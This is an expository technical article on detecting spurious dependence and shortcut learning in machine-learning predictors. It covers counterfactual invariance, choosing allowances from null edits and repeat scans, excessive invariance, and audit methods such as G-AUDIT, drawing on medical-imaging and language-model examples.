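# Detecting spurious dependence in learned predictors when expected invariances are only approximately known

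## What spurious dependence is and why expected invariances are uncertain

A predictor is a model that learns from examples to map an input, such as an image or a text, to a label, a score or an answer. It has a spurious dependence when its output changes with a feature that should not matter for the task, such as the scanner that took a medical image or the length of an essay being graded. The problem is also called shortcut learning, dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early twentieth century but was responding to small involuntary movements of its trainer (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, 2026). To detect a spurious dependence, a tester has to state in advance which changes to the input should leave the output unchanged, and testers rarely know this exactly.

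A recent case comes from photoacoustic imaging, which fires laser pulses into tissue and detects the resulting ultrasound. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recognise peripheral artery disease from such images. For one group of networks, they chose training data in which disease and imaging device had a correlation of −0.5. These networks scored well on test data where the correlation was the same or stronger, but their scores fell steadily as the researchers weakened and then reversed it. The networks were biased towards predicting "ill" for images from one device and "healthy" for images from the other. Networks trained on perfectly correlated data made predictions that followed the device alone. Heat maps showed that the image regions with the most influence on these predictions had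 shifted from the central tissue towards areas where each device's noise is clearest, such as the space above the skin.

An ordinary test set, split off at random from the same data, shares the link and so hides the fault. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) puts figures on this with chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Its experimenters selected real images, with their original disease labels, so that each disease class came with its own type of X-ray acquisition. Training went normally and the model reached 97.9% accuracy on validation data with the same pairing. On data without the pairing it got about 40%. (The perfect pairing is a product of the selection; PadChest as a whole does not have it.)

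Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the parts of such a case compactly. Split the input *z* into a core feature, which the task says should decide the output, and a spurious feature. With *y* for the correct answer and ⊥ for statistical independence, the two satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in use.}$$

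During training, but not in use, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks. Among the patients with artery disease, knowing the device helped predict the answer even for someone who already knew what the tissue looked like, but it would not help in a clinic that sends patients to either device at random.

A shortcut is a spurious feature that was predictive in training and that the predictor relies on. Spurious dependence is the wider term, since an output can also change with an irrelevant feature that never predicted anything in training. An expected invariance is the tester's statement that the output should stay the same when a named thing changes. For example, the predicted diagnosis for a patient should stay the same when a different device is used.

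### Correlation in the data and reliance by the predictor

We can't conclude that a predictor uses the scanner just because the scanner correlates with the disease in the dataset, though people often do. Many different rules fit the same dataset, and whether the predictor relies on the scanner depends on which rule it learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, moons are in the other two corners, and the moons are smaller. A network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or location, and no test on similar pictures can tell these rules apart. A fully connected network trained on these pictures used location, and it dropped to random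 guessing once location stopped being informative. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so its design would have prevented it from using this shortcut, even though location would still have been correlated with the label.

Earlier training also affects which features a model uses. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that researchers at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction records. Both were trained first on everyday photographs and last on the same 250 experimental records, but one was also trained on simulated records in between. Their accuracy was similar, but robustness tests and attention maps indicated that the network without the simulated records used background texture and pixel noise,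 while the other used the diffraction peaks that the crystal structure produces.

A predictor can carry information about a feature in its internal representation without using it. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examines a network that recognises which standard view of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. In the full dataset, the scanner is mildly informative about the view: one scanner model took about 30% of the head images and under 20% of the abdomen images. A second classifier could identify the scanner from the network's internal representation with an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the directions the network used to classify the view were nearly at right angles to those that identified the scanner, about as unrelated as expected by chance. The experimenters then discarded images until most images of each view came from a single scanner, and retrained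 the network. The two sets of directions became more aligned, while accuracy stayed about the same. Alignment is only a proxy for reliance, since the method doesn't test whether changing the scanner changes the output, but the difference between the two training sets is hard to explain otherwise.

A control experiment by Bender and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Networks trained to identify which device produced an image did so perfectly, but networks trained to recognise the disease, on data where device and health were unrelated, treated patients from both devices about the same.

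Whether a model will rely on a shortcut or the core feature is partly predictable. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, collect evidence that models tend to use the shortcut when it is easier to learn than the core feature, or when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. They also note exceptions to the first tendency. Testers can use these tendencies to decide where to look for spurious dependence, but they still have to check the trained predictor.

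### Senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both of the correlated variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 works on the subject and found that machine-learning researchers mostly use other criteria. They call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task or fails to hold on new data, when a human would not use it, or when using it does harm.

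The standards often agree, as they do for a well-known pneumonia detector that Bell and Wang discuss. The detector had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the edge of the X-ray. Hospitals differ in where they put the token and in how much pneumonia they see, so the token predicts the label. But it is irrelevant to the disease and useless at a new hospital, no physician would use it to diagnose pneumonia, and relying on it could harm a patient.

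A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. It is also stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides fairly well from the light at night. Similarly, a predictor may be useful without being human-like. Image classifiers rely on surface texture where people rely on shape. Many researchers count this against the classifiers, but Geirhos and colleagues add that in medicine one may want a system that improves on human judgement. A dependence may also be stable but harmful. A hiring tool at Amazon marked down women's résumés because it had learned from those of mostly male applicants. A pattern like that may well persist in next year's applications, and the objection to it would then have to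 rest on the harm.

The causal sense of "spurious" is also problematic because the label often causes the feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) criticizes researchers for stretching the term to cover any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. Pneumonia, for example, causes the shadow on a lung X-ray, so a rule that admitted only causes of the label would discard the best evidence in the image.

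Defining spurious correlations by their instability also leaves a gap, because someone must specify the conditions across which a correlation should be stable. No correlation survives every conceivable change of the data, so, as Bell and Wang observe, all correlations would be spurious if they had to hold everywhere. The strength of a correlation doesn't determine whether it is spurious either. The definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the suspect attribute to occur with more than one label in the training data. Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can also be spurious, and the PadChest experiment, in which disease and acquisition were perfectly paired, supports their objection.

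The remaining sense of "spurious" is irrelevance to the task, which depends on what someone wants to predict. Steinmann and colleagues use the standard example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, both in the world and in the dataset. If the task is to classify the bird, the background is the spurious feature, but if the task is to classify the habitat in the same photographs, the background is the core feature and the bird is spurious. This sense is the most workable for a tester because "should not matter for the task" translates directly into an expected invariance. Instability from one hospital or year to the next can then be evidence that the predictor violates that invariance.

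### Two causal stories behind one dataset

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that training inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify the right invariances. It counts the direct causes of the label as the stable, legitimate features. A small example illustrates most of the argument. The data are pictures of digits with two binary features, shape and colour, and a binary label. Half the pictures come from each of two environments (conditions of collection), and nobody has recorded which picture came from which.

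Suppose shape determines the label with some noise, so that the two agree in 75% of cases in both environments. Colour depends on the label, and agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. Shape is the core feature and colour is the potential shortcut.

Now suppose the reverse, that colour determines the label and shape depends on the label. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of cases in both environments. Shape agrees with it in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall.

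The two stories give identical data when the environments are pooled. Both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases, only the colour matches in 21.25%, only the shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Where the features disagree, colour is right nearly twice as often as shape, so the most accurate rule is to follow colour. That rule is what the task requires under one story and a shortcut under the other. More data of the same kind would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

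Lin and colleagues built both worlds from images of handwritten digits. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with three methods designed to avoid shortcuts. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a second model with emphasis on the cases that a first model gets wrong. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an ordinary first model to guess the environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is given the true environments and looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment.

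| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that isn't given the environments does well in one setting and fails badly in the other. EIIL looks like a solution when tested only where shape is the core feature, as in the usual benchmark. Lin and colleagues attribute such successes to assumptions built into the methods, such as the assumption that an ordinary first model will rely mainly on the spurious feature. When that assumption is false, the method keeps the spurious feature instead of the core one.

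Their general theorem extends the example to all data that arise in this way: another process can produce the same distribution with different invariant features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves a similar result for graph data, and avoids this problem by assuming that the relative strength of the two correlations stays consistent across environments. Recorded environments also avoid it, because they show which agreement rate changes. But a record of hospitals or years is information from outside the input–label pairs, and so is the belief that the relevant features keep the same relation to the label across those hospitals or years.

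### Why the expectation is only approximate

So the expectation has to come from somebody's knowledge of the task, and that knowledge is rough in several ways. One is that the list of irrelevant features is incomplete. The four photoacoustic machines that Bender and colleagues studied were all the same model, but they differed in their broken sensors, thermal noise and laser energy. A tester who had written down only "the scanner model should not matter" would have found nothing to compare. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a similar, older anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

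An invariance can also have real exceptions. Tanaka and colleagues work on predictors that forecast which of several optimisation algorithms will do best at finding the lowest point of an unknown function. They stretch the function's values unevenly but keep their order. Some algorithms use only the order of the values, so they search exactly as before and the forecast should stay the same. For a pair of such algorithms, one predictor's R² (the usual measure of fit, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.85 to 0.23, which shows that it relied on a shortcut. A predictor restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter kept an R² of 0.45. Other algorithms use the values themselves, so the stretching can change which one does best, and the correct forecast changes with it. A test that required unchanged output would then mark correct answers as faults, and a fall in R² could mean either that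 the predictor relied on a shortcut or that it missed a real change in which algorithm does best.

The edits used to test an invariance can be faulty even when the invariance itself is sound. Bender and colleagues corrected their images to remove traces of the imaging device. Their steps included interpolating the broken sensors, filtering out ring-shaped noise and aligning the depth. A normalised measure of the dependence between image and device fell from 0.440 to 0.189, and the visible artefacts largely disappeared. A network could still identify the device perfectly from the full corrected image, and almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) from a patch three millimetres square. A tester who saw a disease classifier give the same diagnoses before and after correction might conclude that it does not depend on the device, but the classifier may be using the trace that the correction left behind. *Weight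 Space Correlation Analysis* notes that edits work best for localised objects, such as a medical support device visible in the image, and adapt poorly to properties such as scanner type, which have no single location in the image.

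## Writing down an expected invariance and how far it may fail

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues put the idea of an expected invariance into a formal definition. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), they write *Z* for the variable that should not matter, such as the scanner, and *X*(*z*) for the input that would have arisen if *Z* had taken the value *z* and nothing else had intervened. Counterfactual invariance means that changing *Z* alone never changes the output of the predictor *f*:

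$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

except in cases that have probability zero. The definition applies to individual cases. For each biopsy, the output for the image from one scanner must equal the output for the image that another scanner would have produced.

Most datasets contain only one of those two images. Pathology is an exception, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several machines. *SCORPION* (2025), for example, provides images of each tissue region from five scanners. But nobody can repeat the writing of a film review with a different genre, so the tester has to construct the missing version or look for signs of the invariance in ordinary data.

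### Signs of invariance in ordinary data

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that *Z* does not influence. If that part is associated with *Z* in the data, the predictor's output may be too, even though changing *Z* would not change the output. Veitch and colleagues show that this association depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

In their example of an input that causes the label, a predictor reads a product review and forecasts whether shoppers will mark it as helpful. The review's sentiment should not affect the forecast, but it is correlated with helpfulness because books get more positive reviews and people who buy books are more likely to click "helpful". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones compare the product with a rival, and the predictor forecasts "helpful"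 for exactly those. It forecasts "helpful" for 50% of each group, so its output is independent of sentiment. Suppose also that shoppers mark as helpful 90% of positive reviews with a comparison and 50% of those without, against 60% and 20% of negative reviews. Among the reviews that shoppers found helpful, the predictor was right about 64% of the positive ones (0.9/1.4) and 75% of the negative ones (0.6/0.8). Comparing only reviews with the same true label therefore shows a difference between the groups, even though the predictor ignores sentiment.

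The reverse happens when the label causes the input. Here the predictor infers a film's star rating from the text of a review, which the reviewer wrote to explain the rating. The prediction should not depend on genre, but fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. Suppose 80% of romantic-comedy reviews and 50% of horror reviews are favourable. Suppose also that the predictor ignores genre and classifies 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones as favourable. It will then predict "favourable" for 74% of romantic-comedy reviews and 50% of horror reviews. A tester who expected equal rates would wrongly report a dependence on genre, even though the rate among truly favourable reviews is 90% for both genres.

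With *Y* for the true label, an invariant predictor therefore satisfies

$$f(X) \perp Z \;\text{ (input causes label)}, \qquad f(X) \perp Z \mid Y \;\text{ (label causes input)}.$$

The condition on the left assumes that *Y* and *Z* are correlated through a common cause, such as product type in the shopping example. If the correlation comes from how the data were selected, the condition on the right can apply even when the input causes the label.

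Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a predictor more sensitive to the attribute it should ignore. Veitch and colleagues trained language models to predict from an Amazon review whether the product was tagged "Clothing", a task in which the label causes the text. They penalised some models for any dependence between output and sentiment, and others only for dependence among reviews with the same label. The second penalty matches the task's causal structure. When they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, outputs changed less under the second penalty than with no penalty, and more under the first.

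### Independence is weaker than invariance

Both conditions describe groups of cases, so a predictor can meet them and still break the invariance in every case. An example from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) can be adapted to scanners. Suppose a network diagnoses half of the patients as ill on scanner A and healthy on scanner B, and does the reverse for the other half. If patients go to either scanner at random, each scanner produces 50% "ill" results, so the output is independent of the scanner. Yet moving any patient to the other scanner would reverse the diagnosis. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a predictor with two possible outputs, no set of independences bounds the probability that *f*(*X*(*z*)) equals *f*(*X*(*z*′)).

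The example is contrived, and in the Amazon experiments the right independence was associated with more stable outputs. A failed independence check is good evidence against invariance if the tester has the causal structure right, but passing is weak evidence for it, including when the check compares hospitals or other environments.

Independence is also a poor guide to which invariances a tester should write down. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) tests this idea on a small grammar. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". The verb and adjective phrases alone determine the sentiment.

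Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, although the correct label is invariant to replacing it with "sushi". Now suppose they also use negation in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. "Delicious" then appears as often in negative sentences ("wasn't delicious") as in positive ones, and so does "not". Neither word is informative on its own, but adding or removing "not" reverses the correct label. A tester who treated uninformative words as irrelevant would therefore require the predictor to ignore negation. Eisenstein concludes that the words to worry about are those that predict the label although, on a plausible causal account of the task, changing them would not change it.

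### From exact equality to an allowance

Exact equality is often too much to ask. Fawkes and Evans also show that when all variables are discrete, in almost all causal models the only invariant predictors are those that use nothing *Z* influences. If *Z* influences every part of the input, as a scanner influences every pixel, that leaves only predictors with a constant output. A usable statement therefore needs an allowance *ε*, the amount of change that the tester will accept:

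$$\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f(X(z)),\, f(X(z'))\big)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } z, z' \in R.$$

Here *R* is the permitted range of the variable, such as a list of scanners, and *d* is the distance between two outputs. The average excludes the known exceptions. For example, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, changed the patient's gender in case descriptions to see whether treatment advice changed. They first removed cases where gender does matter, such as ovarian cancer, prostate cancer and pregnancy.

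If *d* is 1 when the decision changes and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is the flip rate. If *d* is the difference between two scores, the left-hand side can be quite different. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites findings that classifiers of dividing cells rank the cells about equally well when a different scanner digitises the slide, but give them different probabilities. A laboratory with a fixed cut-off would then detect a different share of the dividing cells.

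Scores can also shift with little effect on decisions. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked a language model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it changed the decision only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did. Anyone who uses both scores and decisions therefore needs a separate allowance for each.

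### Setting the allowance

An allowance is useful only if it is at least as large as the background variation, because a tester can't attribute smaller changes to the suspected variable. Some of this variation is noise between runs. A language model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question differently when asked again. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the effect of an edit with the spread of these repeated answers.

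An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same file, so noise in its output comes from making the image. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, which reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's file on a program that looks for cancer in scanned prostate biopsies, also lists results from a test in which one operator scanned slides repeatedly on one scanner. The program labelled cancer slides "cancer" 99.0% of the time and benign slides "benign" 94.4% of the time. These rates combine variation between scans with errors that recur on every scan. To set an allowance, the tester needs the share of slides whose result changes from one scan to the next.

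Noise between runs is usually too low a baseline, since a predictor may react to any edit. Null edits, which resemble the real edit in kind and size but leave the suspected variable unchanged, measure this reaction. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%.

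The null edit has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. With a smaller model, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Gourabathina and colleagues had found that gender and style edits affected language models more than clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two models with matched paraphrases as the baseline, and only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, none of them for gender. Sampling noise alone would have been a misleading baseline, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded it disappeared when the paraphrases were the baseline. However, some paraphrases may have altered the medical meaning, which would inflate the baseline and hide real effects.

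A high flip rate is still a problem when null edits produce it too. DeepSeek-R1's results give no evidence that it is especially sensitive to gender, but it changes one answer in seven after a harmless rewording, which is a separate fault. If we set the allowance from null edits alone, the most erratic predictors would get the largest allowances.

Experts provide a reference independent of the predictor. If they change their answers after an edit more often than they do on a second look at the unedited case, the edit may have altered something relevant. Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, had pathologists diagnose the same cases from glass slides and from scans, more than 30 days apart. The two diagnoses agreed in 93.9% of cases, but the scans may not explain all of the disagreement in the other 6%. In a companion study,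 pathologists who identified tissue features in the same images twice agreed with themselves only 88.1% of the time, or 92.9% after the researchers excluded readings affected by a mistake in the answer form. The tasks differ, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of scanning, but the results show why experts also need a null condition in which they judge the same unedited case twice.

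MedPerturb can't supply such a figure. Gourabathina and colleagues never showed any of the 36 medical students two versions of the same case, so that they wouldn't notice the edits. Differences between versions therefore include ordinary disagreement between people, which was large. In one type of edit, a language model turned the cases into dialogues and then summaries. After these edits, the students recommended that patients manage at home over 30% more often, while the advice from the language models being tested barely changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down symptoms. If so, the expected invariance was false for those edits, and the students were right to change their answers.

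Disagreement between human experts is also a lax standard for a model's consistency. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from Iraq on three scanners and had three AI models grade the cancers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pathologists agreed with one another at 0.799, while each model's grades agreed across scanners at more than 0.90. If the models had been allowed to vary as much as the pathologists disagreed, a much less stable model would have passed.

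The upper limit on the allowance should depend on how much harm errors would cause. In a laboratory that handles 10,000 slides a year, a flip rate of 1% means 100 changed results, and their importance depends on what changed. Wharton and colleagues counted a disagreement as major only if the two diagnoses would lead to a clinically significant difference in the patient's care. They decided beforehand that scans could be at most 4 percentage points less accurate than glass slides. The observed difference was 0.61 points, with an upper confidence limit of 1.59. Setting the margin in advance matters because a tester who has seen the result can always find an allowance that the predictor meets. If background variation exceeds the upper limit, the predictor is too unstable for the job, whichever variable is responsible.

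### Predictors that ignore too much

Tilting a handwritten digit slightly doesn't change which digit it is, but rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9. If a tester writes down that rotation should not matter, a predictor that ignores rotation and calls both digits 6 will pass the test, even though it gets the 9 wrong.

A predictor with a constant output meets the definition of invariance under any allowance, including zero, because *d* = 0 for every pair of inputs. Training can produce such a predictor. When Veitch and colleagues set their penalty too high on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the model gave the same answer to every case, and its accuracy in the worst group of cases fell to zero.

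Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that image classifiers can be too invariant to relevant changes in their input, as well as too sensitive to irrelevant ones. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training a model to withstand small input changes, a standard remedy for excess sensitivity, makes excessive invariance worse.

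*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest measurements. One classifier the researchers attacked had a mathematical guarantee that its predictions would stay correct for 87% of the test digits if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another. The researchers took 100 digits, found a similar-looking example of a different digit for each, and changed the image to look more like it within the 0.4 limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand, then asked 40 people what they saw in the altered images.

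The classifier gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, which exceeded its guarantee on the invariance test. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of these images, and on 12% of those altered by hand. In general, more robust classifiers agreed with people less often. When changes of up to 0.3 made people read an image as a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed 0% of the time. These experiments used only simple digits because no one could yet make classifiers of more complex images robust to changes this large.

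The problem here was the permitted range, and a smaller limit on pixel changes would only partly fix it. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size to the original, where it was invisible. They also proved that finding a distance measure that always puts inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone with such a measure could classify each new input by its nearest labelled neighbour. It is safer to define the permitted range in terms of the task, for example as tilts of up to 15 degrees.

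An expected invariance also needs a companion list of changes that must alter the output. As a check on their method, Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" Their two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. Human reviewers should confirm that each such change alters the correct answer. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that an earlier algorithm for making such edits assigned wrong labels, and used human labels instead.

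### A specification for one predictor

US regulators already require much of this information for software that analyses pathology slides. Under the rule that Innolitics reproduces, the manufacturer must name the scanners the software needs, measure variation within and between scanners, and describe situations in which the software may fail.

The table below gives a possible specification for one of the models that Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested, a network trained on Swedish and Norwegian biopsies to grade prostate cancer. The numerical limits are illustrative. A serious change is one between "benign" and grade 2 or higher, which follows the definition of a serious error that the researchers set in advance.

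| Item | Specification | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The scanner that digitises the slide | The tissue on the glass is the same, so the correct grade is too |
| Permitted range | Hamamatsu NanoZoomer 2.0 HT, Leica Aperio GT450 DX and Grundium Ocus40, at 40× magnification | Muhammad Ali and colleagues scanned every slide on all three; other scanners need their own test |
| Allowance for any change of grade | At most 4 percentage points more changes between scanners than between repeat scans on one scanner | Repeat scans serve as null edits; the 4 points are borrowed from the accuracy margin of Wharton and colleagues |
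| Allowance for serious changes | At most 1% of slides | Such a change could alter treatment; the network made serious errors on 1.5% of slides when compared with two pathologists |
| Known exceptions | Scans out of focus; a new section cut from the same tissue block | Automatic focusing sometimes failed and staff had to rescan; a new section contains different tissue, so its correct grade may differ |
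| Changes that must alter the output | On each scanner, the network detects at least 95% of cancers and clears at least 90% of benign slides | This excludes a constant output; on the Hamamatsu scanner the network reached 97.1% and 94.5% |

The kappa values above 0.90 suggest that the network would do well, but they don't give the number of serious changes. Checking the allowed rate of serious changes also takes many slides. If none of the 339 slides showed a serious change between two scanners, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.9%. A single serious change would raise that bound to 1.4%, above the allowed rate.

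## Choosing which dependences to test, including ones nobody listed

Checking the effect of a single variable, such as the scanner, can take hundreds of slides, so a tester cannot check every variable that should not affect the predictions. The easiest candidates for testing to find are the attributes that a dataset already records, such as each patient's age or clinic. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for ranking these attributes. It needs only the dataset, so a tester can use it before anyone trains a predictor.

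### Ranking recorded attributes

G-AUDIT gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute *A* tells about the label *Y*. It is their mutual information,

$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. After rescaling, 0 means that the attribute tells no more than chance would, and 1 means that it settles the label. Detectability measures how well a model can read the attribute from the input.

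A likely shortcut both predicts the label and can be detected in the input. The year in which a clinic took a photograph may predict cancer, but a predictor whose only input is the photograph can't use the year unless the image contains information about it. A predictor is also unlikely to learn a visible attribute that doesn't help predict the label.

Estimating utility requires only the recorded labels and attributes. To estimate detectability, Drenkow and colleagues divide the dataset into several parts, train a model on all but one part to predict the attribute from the input, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every case has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

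A model may predict an attribute without detecting it, by recognising the label and guessing from that. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT. They left photographs of skin lesions unaltered but tagged some as having an artifact, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks trained to predict the tag did well above chance because they could recognise malignancy. When the researchers counted only the information that the prediction gave about the tag beyond what the label gave, every confidence interval included zero. They also added real artifacts, such as image compression, in 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association with the label. The method detected the artifact in 32 of these. The other four all involved very mild compression, which had almost no effect on the predictors.

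G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate attribute model for each label value when the label causes the input, as a disease causes the look of a lesion. When the input causes the label, G-AUDIT leaves out this correction because it would create false links. Suppose disease and injuries both raise the risk of death but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so a model could partly predict injuries from signs of disease.

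Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
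| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most suspicious attributes describe the image file rather than the patient. The researchers had resized and cropped all the photographs to the same dimensions, yet networks could still predict the original sizes. Height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, which leave traces in the resized images.

To see what a utility as small as 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial, fully visible mark to the photographs and trained a predictor at each of several utilities. They then tested the predictors on photographs where the mark was paired with the opposite label. When the mark's utility matched that of the year or the image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since real attributes are harder to see than the mark and their association with the label seldom reverses completely.

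Another task was to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient in 5,201 passages from health records. Medical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for two of the three kinds of wording. This doesn't rule out dependence on race or sex, because specialty is partly a proxy for them. All the obstetrics patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value may reflect a hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition.

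G-AUDIT measures the opportunity for a shortcut, so a tester still has to check whether a given predictor uses it. An attribute with zero utility can still affect performance. For example, a predictor may do worse on dark skin because it was trained on few examples of it, even if skin colour carries no information about malignancy. Because the method scores attributes one at a time, it would also miss two that predict the label only in combination, like the words "not" and "delicious" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews.

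Someone also has to decide which attributes should matter. When Pavlak and colleagues ranked the attributes of another skin-lesion collection, HAM10000, they first set aside age, sex and body location as clinically relevant. Of the remaining attributes, the source of the data ranked first, ahead of skin colour, rulers in the image and ink marks on the skin. They could rank rulers and ink marks only because other researchers had annotated them. The ISIC audit had no column for either. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin.

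### Searching for attributes nobody recorded

A tester without a list of attributes has to look for anomalies, which requires some idea of what a predictor without shortcuts would look like. Researchers have used at least four such ideas.

| Where to look | What counts as normal | What the search needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Within a class, errors are about as common with any irrelevant attribute as without it | Labelled cases that the predictor gets wrong, and a way to describe them | Shortcuts that never fail on the labelled cases |
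| Disagreement between models | Models that agree on the training data also agree on new inputs | Unlabelled inputs where shortcut and core feature point to different answers | Shortcuts that hold in all available inputs |
| Class weights | A concept unrelated to the classes is about equally close to all of them | The model's weights and a vocabulary of concepts | Features that the vocabulary can't describe |
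| Internal representations | Cases from different classes share no component that alone produces the same prediction | The model's representations and labelled errors | Shortcuts that cause no errors |

### Errors with something in common

A predictor that relies on a shortcut should make many of its mistakes on cases where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an attribute as an error attribute if, among cases of one true class, the error rate is much higher with the attribute than without it. A group of cases with such a high error rate is an error slice. Since nobody knows the attribute in advance, most methods first cluster similar cases and then try to name what the cases in each cluster share.

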